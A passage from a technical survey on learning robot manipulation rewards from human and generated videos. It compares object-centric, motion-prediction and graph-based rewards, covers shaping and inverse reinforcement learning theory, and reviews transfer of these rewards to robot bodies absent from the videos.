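| Pick up a mug and place it | 90% | 95% |
| Pour | 85% | 95% |
| Open a cabinet | 90% | 95% |
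| Fold a cloth | 35% | 80% |
| Stand a peg up against a wall | 45% | 85% |

When the systems received paths from real demonstrations instead of generated ones, the gap on folding shrank to five points (90% against 95%), so most of the advantage on that task came from coping with flawed predictions. The reinforcement learning policy also had the hand-written completion signal during practice, which may explain part of the advantage.

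Yu and colleagues also added random jitter to the generated paths, and even the largest amount lowered no task's success rate by more than 5 percentage points. When they shifted the end of the path by a large amount as well, pouring fell from 95% to 75% and folding from 80% to 65%. Averaging over 128 points removes jitter but can't correct a path that leads to the wrong place.

The peg task also shows why predicting a path can help. A reward based only on the start and end positions of a few points gave the robot too little guidance, much as rewarding the final pose failed for the plate and the dish rack in the experiment by Lum and colleagues. But the paths are two-dimensional, so the method may struggle when an object rotates out of the image plane, as a bottle cap does when someone unscrews it.

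All of these policies ran in simulation. For the real-robot study, Yu and colleagues recorded five human demonstrations of each of four tasks, then moved an arm through scripted motions that matched them. The matching reward between the human and robot videos rose steadily, which shows that a human hand and a gripper can produce similar point tracks in real footage. But they trained no policy on the real robot, so the study doesn't show that one could learn from the reward. The scripted motions were also all meant to succeed, so the study didn't test whether the reward stays low when the robot fails, as a useful reward must.

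### Scoring each step against a prediction

A path predicted at the start for the whole task becomes a poor guide once the object leaves it. If the robot knocks a mug sideways, the path still begins from the mug's old position. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* describes Motion Prediction Reward (MPR), which avoids this by predicting one step at a time from the current image.

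For a task such as opening a microwave, the researchers collect clips with a matching label from two large first-person video datasets. Vision programs find the microwave and track a grid of points. Because the camera moves with the wearer's head, the software subtracts the average motion of the background from the motion of the object. A network then learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame, given the image, the current points and the fraction of the task's time that has passed.

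When the robot tries the task, the same programs track points on its microwave. For each point, the reward compares the predicted movement p with the observed movement q:

max( (p · q) / (‖p‖ ‖q‖), 0 )

The score is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual movements, with negative values set to zero. If the prediction is 4 pixels to the right and the point moves 3 right and 3 up, the score is about 0.71. If the point moves left, the score is 0. The length of the movement doesn't affect the score, so a slow pull on the door earns the same reward at each step as a fast one in the same direction.

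With rewards between 0 and 1, the robots learned to avoid finishing. Completing the task ended the attempt, so a robot could earn more by continuing to move the door. If each step earns 0.8, opening the door in 40 steps gives 32 points, while moving it about for 100 steps gives up to 80. The researchers subtracted 1 from every reward. Each step then gives −0.2, and the totals become −8 and −20, so finishing early is better. This fix requires something outside the reward to detect that the door is open and end the attempt.

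### Predicted motion or time remaining

Many rewards learned from video estimate how much time remains until the end of the clip. A network learns to predict this from images, with a frame 50 steps from the end given a value of −50. The robot then gains reward by reaching images with less time remaining. MPR differs in what it learns from the person and in how an interruption affects it.

In a clip where someone opens a microwave in 60 frames, frame 10 has a value of −50. If the person stops at frame 30 for 300 frames to answer the phone, the value of frame 10 drops to −350, although the microwave is in the same state. The pause lowers the value of every frame before it. A network that predicts the next movement avoids this problem because it doesn't count the remaining frames. A long pause still affects MPR somewhat, because MPR also uses the fraction of the clip's time that has passed,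 and the pause shifts that fraction for the other frames.

A time-remaining network also learns the long-term value of a scene from human videos, and must then apply what it learned to images of a robot. MPR takes only the next movement from human videos, and its reinforcement learning algorithm estimates the long-term value from the robot's own attempts.

The researchers tested MPR on a real Franka arm against Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP), a widely used time-remaining network. Each run began with a policy trained to imitate 10 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot. The robot then had 100 attempts to improve, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The learning algorithm could add only limited corrections to the starting policy. The table gives average success rates over three runs, with 20 test attempts each.

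| Task | Starting policy | After practice with VIP | After practice with MPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Practice with VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks. In a failed microwave attempt, the gripper missed the handle and pulled back anyway. VIP still gave some reward, while MPR gave none because the door hadn't moved. In one cloth-folding run with VIP, the robot skipped the first corner, moved its gripper straight to the opposite corner and stopped there. That is where the gripper would be at the end of a successful fold, so the robot had matched the arm's position in the goal image without folding the cloth.

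These results favour rewarding object motion, but the two methods also differ in other ways. VIP is one general network that receives its task as a goal image, while MPR trains a separate network for each task, which takes 12 to 48 hours on two graphics cards. That extra training could explain part of the difference in results. A simulation test supports the focus on objects more directly. When the researchers trained MPR to predict the motion of every point in the scene instead of points on the relevant object, the reward became noisier and the robot learned more slowly.

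MPR's gains also varied between runs, by about 21 points on the microwave and 13 on the counter, so the smallest gain, 16.7 points on wiping, is uncertain. Every run started from a policy that already succeeded in at least 40% of attempts. Human videos from other kitchens were enough to improve a partly working skill in about an hour, but the experiment doesn't test whether the reward could teach the skill without the 10 robot demonstrations.

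## Is the robot's body really absent from these rewards?

Few of the methods described so far score a robot purely by what happens to the objects, and those few usually bring the body in somewhere else, for example by starting the robot off with a copy of the person's hand motion. They include the body because a reward that depends only on objects gives no guidance until the robot touches one.

### Why the reward is flat before contact

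Suppose a gripper is 30 cm from a cup that has to move 40 cm to reach its place beside a plate. If the reward is the negative distance in metres from the cup to its goal, every step scores −0.4 while the cup stands still. A 50-step attempt that never moves the cup totals −20, whether the gripper heads straight for the cup, backs away from it or waves about above the table. The robot learns nothing from attempts that all score the same. An object-following reward has the same problem. Its score changes from step to step as the target moves along the demonstrated path, but it changes identically in every attempt that misses the cup.

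The robot then has to find the cup by luck. If it moves 2 cm per step in random directions, it typically needs about 225 steps to get 30 cm from where it started, and the cup lies in only one of the directions it could have gone. To lift the cup, it also has to close the gripper at the right moment.

Designers usually solve this with an *approach term*, an extra reward for bringing the gripper closer to the object. In the notation used for object-centric rewards earlier, the total becomes

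R(s) = r(φ(s)) + λ · a(gripper, object)

where *a* rises as the gripper gets closer and λ sets how much that counts. The first part still ignores the body, but the second doesn't.

An approach term can itself be nearly flat at larger distances. In the one Yu and colleagues use for following generated paths, moving from 10 cm to 8 cm away raises the reward by about 0.024, while moving from 30 cm to 28 cm raises it by about 0.0006, 40 times less. A robot that starts far away may need a term that falls off more gradually with distance.

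A robot can sometimes learn even when its reward stays flat until it moves the object. *GORDON* leaves the gripper out of its reward completely, yet a robot trained on its learned distance alone usually opened the shoe box. Presumably the robot's early random motions moved the lid often enough for it to learn which motions raised the reward.

### Where the body comes back in

A robot's body can enter the task setup through the reward, the motion or pose the robot starts from, or limits on what the robot tries. It also enters through what the policy observes, but that is harmless here because it doesn't change which outcomes score well.

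| Method | In the reward | In the starting motion or pose | In what the robot tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Entity Graphs, Sieb and colleagues | offset between hand or gripper and object | opening and closing of the gripper, copied from the person | – |
| GraphIRL, Kumar and colleagues | gripper as one node of the graph | – | – |
| X-Sim, Dan and colleagues | approach term | – | – |
| HuDOR, Guzey and colleagues | – | retargeted fingertip path and wrist pose | a few fingertip directions, chosen by hand |
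| *EgoEngine* | closeness to the person's motion, finger contact | retargeted motion of the whole hand | corrections to that motion |
| *GORDON* | – | a motion planner places the arm between stages | – |

X-Sim's reward involves the robot's body the least. Its approach term brings the gripper near the relevant objects. The reward doesn't refer to the person's hand, which Dan and colleagues don't track when they train the policy.

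The cost in Visual Entity Graphs also compares the robot's gripper with the person's hand. While the person is only reaching, no object moves, so all the guidance comes from the edge between the hand and the object it will move next. Sieb and colleagues write that reaching and grasping can't easily be inferred from object motion, and that imitating the hand "critically improves performance" there. Their success tables don't include a run without the hand edge, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

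The edge between the gripper and the block normally had a weight of 1, the same as edges between objects, but the experimenters raised it to 50 for a push with a sharp 90-degree turn. At that weight, a 1 cm error in the gripper's offset from the block is penalized as much as a 50 cm error in the block's offset from the ring. To make the turn, the robot has to stop pushing one side of the block and go round to push another, and the block's position gives it no guidance during that move. In a different push, the experimenters forced the gripper to stay closed, so the robot couldn't just repeat the path of the demonstrator's hand. It learned that task at the ordinary weight, using the hand as a loose guide.

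Kumar and colleagues call GraphIRL's reward "embodiment invariant", although its graph contains the hand or gripper. The reward is invariant to the body's appearance, since the network receives bounding boxes and no pixels, but not to its size or position. If a hand fills a box 100 pixels wide and a gripper fills one 40 pixels wide, the boxes' corners are 30 pixels apart horizontally even when both are centred on the same spot. In their Reach task, only the gripper moves, so the reward has to measure the body's position.

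*EgoEngine* turns videos from a wearable camera into robot demonstrations. It converts the person's fingertip and wrist motion into a robot motion, then corrects this in simulation until the object follows its recorded path. Its full reward can include a penalty for leaving the converted motion:

−( β₁ · ‖x − x*‖² + β₂ · θ² + β₃ · ‖q − q*‖² )

Here x is the position of the robot's wrist, θ is the angle between its orientation and the converted one, q holds the finger joint angles, and the stars mark the converted values. For tasks meant for the real robot, the weights on wrist position, wrist orientation and finger angles are 0.2, 1.0 and 0. With positions in metres, the penalty is 0.002 for a wrist 10 cm out of place and about 0.27 for one turned 30 degrees away. In effect, the term keeps the wrist close to the person's orientation and doesn't constrain the fingers. The finger weight is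 zero because the converted finger motions are noisy.

The same system switches this penalty off for simulation tests on TACO, a dataset of people using tools with both hands. In the real-robot tasks, where the object paths come from video, *EgoEngine* tolerates position errors of up to 8 cm and rotation errors of up to 2.5 radians, about 143 degrees. Such loose tolerances barely constrain how the robot holds the object, which may be why the hand's motion counts for more in these tasks. In simulation, *EgoEngine* measures success by the object path alone.

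### An object-only reward can still depend on a hand

HuDOR's reward contains no trace of the body, so by the definition above it is purer than X-Sim's. But its robot begins each attempt with the wrist where the person's wrist was, then moves its four fingertips along the person's recorded path. The policy learns only corrections, and only in some directions. Four fingertips with three coordinates each make 12 numbers. Guzey and colleagues chose which of them the robot could vary for each task:

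| Task | Fingertip coordinates the robot could vary | Out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Slide a card | two directions of the thumb | 2 |
| Pick up bread | one direction of every finger | 4 |
| Open a music box | all directions of thumb and index finger | 6 |
| Slide a sheet of paper | two directions of every finger | 8 |

This let the robot learn within an hour on real hardware, but it also rules out most of the ways the robot might do the task. In the card task, the other ten numbers stay on the person's path, so the robot can't discover that its index and middle fingers would pinch the card better, even though that grasp would also earn the reward. Guzey and colleagues list as a limitation that the useful directions must be known in advance. A robot with no thumb would need a new list of directions and a new way to convert the fingertip path.

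X-Sim's approach term, by contrast, changes the score but leaves the robot free to find its own grip. So whether the reward formula mentions the body is a poor guide to how much a method depends on the body. A reward term changes which behaviour counts as best, while a starting motion or a limit on exploration changes which behaviours the robot tries in the first place.

How much a starting motion helps depends on the task. In *EgoEngine*'s simulation tests, replaying the converted human motion without correction succeeded for 17% of the TACO demonstrations and 10% of those filmed for the real-robot tasks. After correction, the rates were 83% and 90%. The replayed motion rarely completed the task, but it gave the search a useful starting point. Such a starting point matters more in a system that ends the attempt when the object falls too far behind its reference. With an 8 cm limit, the attempt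 ends if the robot is still searching for the bottle when the recorded bottle has moved 8 cm.

Motion Prediction Reward also depends on the policy the robot starts with. Its runs began with a policy that could already open the microwave some of the time, so the robot didn't have to find the handle from scratch.

### What happens when the robot leaves the graph

Protopapa and colleagues provide a direct test of removing the body from a graph-based reward. They returned to the recorded successes and failures on the two-shoe task, which they had also used to compare training losses, and calculated

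ρ = average total reward of successes / average total reward of failures

All the rewards are negative, so a lower ρ means the reward separates successes from failures more clearly. If successes average −63 and failures −100, ρ is 0.63. At ρ = 1, the reward doesn't separate them. The noisy columns show the same test with random errors added to every box, typically 1 cm along each axis and 5% in size.

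| Reward | Robot in the graph | Robot left out | Robot in, noisy boxes | Robot out, noisy boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphIRL | 0.794 | 0.877 | 0.785 | 0.876 |
| *GORDON* | 0.760 | 0.629 | 0.985 | 0.583 |

Masking the robot made GraphIRL worse and *GORDON* better. Protopapa and colleagues note that *GORDON* with the robot included still beats GraphIRL with the robot masked, so masking explains only part of *GORDON*'s advantage. That part is large, though, because *GORDON* leads by only 0.034 when both include the robot, and masking the robot improves *GORDON* by a further 0.131.

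The same change may have opposite effects because the two networks use the rest of the scene differently. GraphIRL averages all its nodes equally, so the gripper's position could be a useful clue to which stage the task has reached. *GORDON* already gives extra weight to objects that have moved, and may not need the clue. It also removes the robot more thoroughly. Leaving the robot out of the average would still let neighbouring nodes absorb information about where the arm is, so *GORDON* blanks the robot's node and cuts its edges before the network runs. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

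Random errors shouldn't improve a reward, yet they improved the masked *GORDON*'s ratio from 0.629 to 0.583. The table gives no measure of spread for its ratios, and a shift of 0.046 from noise alone makes GraphIRL's loss of 0.083 look less certain. *GORDON*'s ratio of 0.985 with noisy boxes and the robot included is harder to dismiss, since it means the reward could barely separate success from failure.

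One task is enough to show that removing the robot doesn't always improve a graph-based reward, but not to establish how often it does. The test also scores recorded attempts without training a policy. A reward that excludes the gripper gives the same score to a failure where the gripper stops just short of the shoe and one where it moves away. The ratio ρ doesn't reflect this, although it would affect a robot learning from scratch.

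The result also does not involve a change of body, because the demonstrations and the learner used the same simulated robot. Protopapa and colleagues say they mask the robot's motion "not for cross-embodiment transfer" but to tie the reward to changes in the objects.

### Which body terms assume a hand

A robot arm with a suction pad is a useful test because it has no fingers. X-Sim's approach term works for it unchanged, because any body that acts on objects has some point whose distance to the cup can be measured. GraphIRL's formula also works, since the pad has a bounding box. But the network was trained on the bounding boxes of human hands, and a much smaller box could produce unreliable rewards.

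Visual Entity Graphs are harder to use with a suction gripper. The software matches the tips of a two-finger gripper to the person's thumb and index finger, and closes the gripper when those fingers come together. An engineer could use the same signal to switch on the suction. But the cost on the hand edge also favors placing the pad where the person's hand was relative to the object. If the person lifted a box by its sides and the pad can lift it only from the top, the cost would pull the pad away from the top.

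The other two methods need a robot hand. HuDOR requires four fingertips to follow four recorded paths. *EgoEngine* converts the motion of five fingertips and a wrist, and adds a contact bonus that a robot earns only by touching the object with its thumb and another finger at once, so a suction pad cannot earn it.

Even a generic approach term involves a decision about the body, because someone has to choose which points on the robot and the object to measure between. Measuring to the object's centre, the obvious choice, sometimes works badly. Suppose a gripper pushing a square block 8 cm wide has to go round to the next side. It starts 4 cm from the block's centre and has to pass the corner, 5.7 cm from the centre, so it loses approach reward along the way. In the dish-rack task of Lum and colleagues, a term aimed at the plate's centre would lead the hand to the middle of a flat surface that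 it can't grasp. Their robot avoided this problem because it started from a pose copied from the person's hand.

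## How well do these rewards work for bodies absent from the videos?

Different robots can share an object-only reward, but some may learn the wrong thing from it, or nothing. An *unseen embodiment* is a body that appears in none of the videos used to create the reward, such as a two-fingered gripper when every video shows a human hand. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under certain conditions a reward learned from one body's behaviour stays correct for every other body if it depends only on states, not actions. Most of the rewards described so far don't meet those conditions, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

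### Extra reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Adding an approach term to a reward can change which behaviour scores best. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that never does, called *potential-based shaping*. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and pays the robot for changes in that number:

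r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and s′ is the next state. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. The learning algorithm multiplies a reward by γ once for every step of delay.

Over an attempt, these additions cancel except for a term from the first state and one from the last. If the robot passes through states s₀, s₁ and s₂, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, so the total is γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀). The final state's term shrinks towards zero as the attempt goes on, or is zero if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt can end. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every attempt from that start, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This holds for any body, because the cancellation doesn't depend on how the robot moves between states. With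 Φ set to minus the gripper's distance from the cup, an approach term in this form would guide the robot to the cup without affecting which behaviour is best.

Shaping makes *inverse reinforcement learning* ambiguous. This method infers a reward from demonstrations by finding one that makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. Since the same behaviour is optimal under r and r̂, demonstrations can't show which one the demonstrator was following. The difference doesn't matter for a robot with the demonstrator's body, but it can matter a great deal for a robot with a different body.

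### A robot with its commands swapped

Suppose a cup stands in the middle of a narrow table, with a tray on its left and the table's edge on its right. The robot has three commands, *a*, *b* and *wait*. On the original robot, command *a* pushes the cup onto the tray and command *b* pushes it onto the floor, and the cup then stays where it is. The true reward is 1 for every step the cup spends on the tray and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a cup on the tray has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A cup in its starting position has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the robot can put it on the tray in one step, and a cup on the floor has a value of 0.

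An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that scores state-command pairs could learn the true reward shaped by these values. On the original robot, command a always leads to the tray, so the algorithm can include the tray's value in the score for a. That score is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. Waiting scores 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9, and b scores 0 + 0 − 9 = −9. The original robot therefore picks a, which is correct.

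A second robot has its motor mounted the other way round, so command a pushes the cup onto the floor and command b pushes it onto the tray. The last column gives the true value of each command for this robot.

| Command at the start | Learned score | Result on the original robot | Result on the rewired robot | True value on the rewired robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | tray | floor | 0 |
| wait | −0.9 | cup stays | cup stays | 8.1 |
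| b | −9 | floor | tray | 9 |

The rewired robot pushes the cup onto the floor because a has the highest learned score. A reward of 1 for a cup on the tray would have led it to choose b. The mistake was scoring each command by its outcome on another body, not the shaping itself. If the algorithm had kept the potential as a separate function of the next state, the rewired robot would have scored −9 for a and 0 for b.

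### When a reward on states carries over

The theorem by Fu and colleagues concerns changes in the *dynamics*, the rule by which actions change the state, which depends on the robot's body. Suppose the true reward depends only on the current state, and inverse reinforcement learning finds a reward that also depends only on the state and produces the same optimal policy on the demonstrator's body. Then the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, and the two have the same optimal policy under any dynamics. Fu and colleagues also proved that a reward that is correct under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

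The dynamics of the demonstrator's body must satisfy a condition the paper calls decomposability, which requires every state to be linked to every other, either directly or through a chain of links. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. In the cup example, the start can lead to the tray, to the floor or, by waiting, back to itself, so all three states are linked.

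Without the wait command, no state leads to the start, and the condition fails. An algorithm could then give the start a reward of 5 per step. The original robot has to leave the start immediately whatever it does, so action a would still be its best choice and the reward would fit the demonstrations. But a new robot that can wait would collect 5 at every step, worth 50 in total, and never touch the cup. The condition rules out such rewards. A robot that can stand still in any state will usually satisfy it.

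Fu and colleagues built the distinction between reward and shaping into their learning method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from those of the policy in training, using a score of the form

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

The function h can absorb the shaping, which leaves g as the reward. If actions have fixed outcomes and the true reward depends only on the state, g matches the true reward up to a constant, and h matches the long-term value of each state. These values correspond to the 9, 10 and 0 in the cup example. For a new body, the researchers keep g and discard h.

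### What demonstrations leave open

A reward that also depends on the next state can score the change an action produces, so it seems to suit tasks defined by their effects. However, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a reward, when learned from demonstrations, may not carry over at all. On the original robot, command a never pushes the cup onto the floor, so the demonstrations give no information about the reward for that event. An algorithm could assign it +100 and still fit the data perfectly. On the rewired robot, a pushes the cup onto the floor, and the robot would receive the +100 reward.

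Their theorem is more general. If an action has different outcomes on the two bodies, then for any value one chooses, some reward fits all the data from the first body and gives the action that value on the second. This applies to every method that learns only from the demonstrator's policy or something else computed from the long-term values of actions, however much data it has. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result and also concludes that such data are too ambiguous to guarantee transfer. But the result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state, which a reward on the current state alone cannot do.

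Motion Prediction Reward, described earlier, is vulnerable in this way because it scores the movement between two frames. The method doesn't use inverse reinforcement learning, so neither theorem applies directly. Still, its network learned which movements follow which images from videos of people's hands, and it has no data on movements that only a gripper causes.

Even a reward on states can remain ambiguous if the demonstrator always does the best thing. The theorem by Fu and colleagues assumes a demonstrator who picks better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones, so how often each action is chosen shows how much worse it is. Skalse and colleagues found that demonstrations from a perfect expert determine the reward only up to changes that keep the best actions the same. Suppose a person always puts the cup on the tray. A reward of 1 for the tray, 0.5 for the shelf next to it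 and 0 for the floor fits these videos, and so does one with the shelf and floor values swapped. A robot that can't reach the tray would put the cup on the shelf under the first reward and drop it on the floor under the second.

Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity. For robots, this supports learning a reward from videos of several different bodies. A reward that must fit the behavior of both a long stick and a short one is less likely to depend on the particular movements of either.

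### Where the guarantee ends

The theorem ensures that the reward specifies the right outcome for a new robot, but not that the robot can produce it. A gripper that opens 8 cm can't grasp a 12 cm box from the side, even with a correct reward. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics change while the set of states stays the same, and a hand with 20 joints and a gripper with one have different sets of states. Both can share a reward defined on the object state, but that state alone doesn't determine what happens next, since a cup's next movement depends on where the gripper is. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to object-centric rewards, although the reason for preferring outcomes to commands does.

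The goal-distance rewards from XIRL and GraphIRL fall outside the theorem for another reason. Despite having "inverse reinforcement learning" in their names, both methods train a network to align frames and never check whether the reward makes the demonstrations optimal. Their distance behaves more like the function h than like g, because it measures how far along a scene is for the bodies in the videos. If another body has to reach the goal through scenes that the demonstrations don't include, or include in a different order, the distance may measure its progress wrongly.

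Skalse and colleagues warn more broadly that when two settings have very different reachable states, a learned reward's values in the new setting depend mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to generalize. For example, a suction pad can hold a book by its front cover with nothing under it, which videos of human hands are unlikely to show.

### Reusing a reward or reusing a policy

Claims that a method "generalizes across embodiments" can mean different things. The weakest is that the same reward gives sensible scores to recordings of a new body. A stronger claim is that a new body can learn the task by practising with that reward. Neither implies that a policy trained on one body will work on another without retraining, which is much harder because the policy outputs commands for particular motors.

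Fu and colleagues tested the last two claims on the same problem. They trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forward, learned a reward from its behaviour, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. A policy that had copied the healthy ant nearly perfectly couldn't move the damaged one forward. A damaged ant trained with AIRL's state-only reward learned to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, whereas the healthy ant had run sideways.

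| What the damaged ant used | Average score over five runs |
|---|---|
| Policy copied from the healthy ant, no retraining | −58.8 |
| Retrained, state-only reward from an older method | −43.4 |
| Retrained, state-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| Retrained, true reward | 315.5 |

The older method, which scores whole attempts instead of single steps, also learned a reward that depended only on the state. It did little better than the copied policy because it couldn't learn a good reward even for the healthy ant. AIRL's reward got the ant moving, but the ant scored less than half of what it did with the true reward.

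A much smaller test came closer to the theory. In random simulated worlds with 16 states and four actions, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward and produced the best possible behaviour after the researchers changed the outcomes of the actions. With a reward on both states and actions, the behaviour was barely better than acting at random.

### Three sticks and a gripper

Zakka and colleagues created the X-MAGICAL benchmark to test how well learned rewards work on new bodies. In its two-dimensional simulated world, a robot has to push three blocks into a pink zone. The robot has one of four bodies. Three are sticks of different lengths, and the fourth is a round gripper with two arms. All four can turn and drive forwards or backwards, and the gripper can also open and close its arms.

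Because the bodies differ in shape, the long stick can sweep all the blocks together, while the short stick and the gripper often have to move them one at a time. Each body has 1,000 successful demonstrations from policies trained on the true reward. On average, the gripper's demonstrations last 2.3 times as long as the long stick's.

For each of the four bodies, Zakka and colleagues trained XIRL's image network on videos of the other three, then used the resulting reward to train a policy for the body left out. The policy received the positions of the robot and the blocks, and only the reward used images. For all four bodies, policies learned faster with XIRL's reward than with rewards from three other methods of learning from videos. They also learned at least as fast as with the true reward, which is the share of blocks in the zone at the end and so gives no guidance before then.

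This is direct evidence that a robot can learn from a reward trained only on videos of other bodies. The bodies are fairly similar, though. When the medium stick is left out, the training videos still include a shorter and a longer one. Leaving out the gripper is a harder test because the other three bodies can't grasp, but the gripper can also finish the task by pushing. The reward was the same for every body, but the amount of practice ranged from 75,000 steps for the long stick to 500,000 for the short stick and the gripper.

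Kumar and colleagues ran GraphIRL, which replaces images with boxes around objects, on the same four bodies. They also created a version of the world in which the blocks vary in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the test they emphasize, the reward came from videos of three bodies in the plain world, and the fourth body then used it to learn in the varied one.

| What differed from the videos | Body | GraphIRL | XIRL |
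|---|---|---|---|
| Body and look of the blocks | gripper | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Body and look of the blocks | long stick | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Body only | all four | about the same as XIRL | about the same as GraphIRL |

The numbers are success rates. When only the body changed (last row), the two methods did about equally well. This suggests that GraphIRL's large lead in the first two rows came from the new colours and shapes of the blocks, not from object-based rewards transferring better to a new body. GraphIRL's boxes don't record colour, while XIRL's image network was trained only on the plain blocks.

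Every image given to XIRL's network showed the robot's body, yet the learned reward still worked for a body absent from the training videos. Training on three bodies probably helped, because temporal cycle-consistency favors features that the videos share, and stick length varies between them. Training on videos of a single body would do less to make the network ignore that body. Nearly all videos of people handling things show the same kind of body, so results from three sticks and a gripper may overestimate how well image rewards learned from people transfer to robots.

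Tests with human videos are less encouraging for rewards computed from images. Zakka and colleagues trained XIRL on real videos of people pushing a puck and used the reward for a simulated robot arm. The arm learned faster than with the simulator's success reward alone. In the test described earlier, Kumar and colleagues repeated the task without that success reward and with a moving goal. XIRL succeeded in 12.5% of attempts, compared with 46% for GraphIRL. The body, the scene and the position of the goal all differed from the videos, so we can't tell how much the change of body contributed to the gap.

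### Nine ways to pick up pens

Zakka and colleagues also filmed a real-world dataset, X-REAL, in which a person moves five pens into a mug and then into a glass. Its 93 videos show nine bodies, including bare hands using different numbers of fingers, ski gloves, a lobster-claw costume and several tools. The average time to complete the task ranges from 10.8 seconds for a hand with five fingers to 38.1 seconds for a pair of clamps. A full hand can move all the pens at once, while tweezers can move only one at a time.

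The researchers trained one network on all nine and plotted its reward on videos held out of training. With a long-handled grabber, the reward was high for a successful attempt and low for one in which the pens missed the glass at the end. With a bare hand, leaving the pens in the mug earned about half as much reward as finishing the task. The network had learned to detect where the pens were without labels for the pens, cups or tools.

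These plots support only the claim that a reward gives sensible scores across several bodies. Every tool in the test videos had also appeared in training, so none was an unseen embodiment. No robot learned from the reward, and a human arm moved every tool. A natural next test would leave the tweezers out of training, as X-MAGICAL does with one stick, and check whether the reward still rises in tweezers videos as the pens go in one by one.

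### Swapping one robot hand for another

X-MAGICAL's bodies exist only in simulation. In *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, Hong and Zhang (2026) changed the body on a real robot by replacing its right hand. They used three commercial multi-fingered hands: the PSYONIC Ability hand, the ROBOTERA XHand1 and the Inspire hand.

The system starts with a network trained on recordings of people handling objects. Given the recent positions of a hand and an object, it predicts where both will go next, and repeating this produces a complete motion. A program retargets the predicted hand motion to the robot. The robot then practises in simulation with a reward for following the predicted object motion and the retargeted hand motion, for touching the object with its thumb and at least one other finger, and for finishing the task.

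For each new hand, Hong and Zhang kept the prediction network and all the reward terms and weights. They redid the retargeting, adjusted the simulator to match the hand's motors, and trained a new policy instead of transferring one. They report consistent performance across the three hands on real tasks. This supports the claim that a new body can learn from the same reward terms and weights, although the reward isn't strictly identical because each hand has its own retargeted motion to follow.

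This reward gives up to 2 points per step for following the object's position and orientation, and up to 2.1 for following the hand motion. Only 0.1 of that 2.1 is for the finger joints, and the rest is for the position and orientation of the robot's wrist. All three hands were attached to the same type of arm, so every version of the robot could follow the wrist motion, which accounts for most of the hand-motion reward.

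With rewards for following the predicted hand and object motion, the real robot grasped household objects in 77% of attempts and opened hinged objects such as laptops in 53%. When a simple reward for reaching the object replaced both terms, the rates were 30% and 0%. This comparison doesn't show how much each term contributed, but removing only the object term in simulation made learning much slower, so the object term helped.

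The method also works only with some bodies. It treats a robot hand as a subset of the human hand and matches the robot's joints to the corresponding human joints, so it can handle fingers of different lengths and, to some extent, missing fingers, but not a suction pad.

### Following the object when the hand is unreliable

Several experiments described earlier found that following the object worked better than retargeting the hand, and the quality of the hand data was one likely reason. That quality matters even more when the video is generated and the hand in it isn't real. In *Robot Learning from a Physical World Model*, Mao, He and colleagues (2025) gave a video generator a picture of the robot's scene and an instruction, and the generator produced a clip of someone doing the task. Their system, PhysWorld, built a simulated copy of the scene from the clip, tracked the object's position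 and orientation through the clip, and trained a policy to reproduce the object's motion.

A grasping program and a motion planner proposed each movement, and the policy learned corrections to it. The reward was based on closeness to the object's predicted path, with penalties for letting the gripper get too far from the object and for movements the planner couldn't carry out. The object's path came from the video and could be used with any robot, but the grasping program and planner had to suit the particular gripper.

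For comparison, Mao and colleagues reconstructed the hand in the generated video and mapped its finger positions to a path for the gripper.

| Task | Following the object | Following the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Put a book in a bookshelf | 90% | 30% |
| Put a shoe in a shoebox | 80% | 10% |

Mao and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the quality of the generated hands. Video generators often invent hands or change their shape and movement between frames, whereas objects stay more stable and are easier to track when partly hidden. If they are right, the gap should shrink with better video generators or real footage. The result is good evidence for choosing the more reliable signal, but it doesn't show much about whether a perfectly recorded hand would be a worse guide than a perfectly recorded object.

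Two other features of the comparison may have favoured the object-following robot. It practised in simulation, and if the hand-following version simply ran the mapped path, some of the gap is due to that practice. The researchers also counted a generated video as usable only if they could recover the object's position and orientation from it. 70% of clips from Veo 3, the best generator, were usable, compared with only 2% to 36% for three other generators. If the comparison used only usable clips, it left out those where following the object would have failed.

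PhysWorld's results suggest that a change of body would matter most in grasping. Over ten real tasks, it succeeded in 82% of attempts, compared with 67% for an earlier system that also followed object poses from generated videos but grasped and planned without learning. Nearly all the improvement came from grasping, where failures fell from 18% to 3%. Both systems had the same kind of description of what the object should do, but differed in how well the robot's body could carry it out.

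### Bodies that need another strategy or more time

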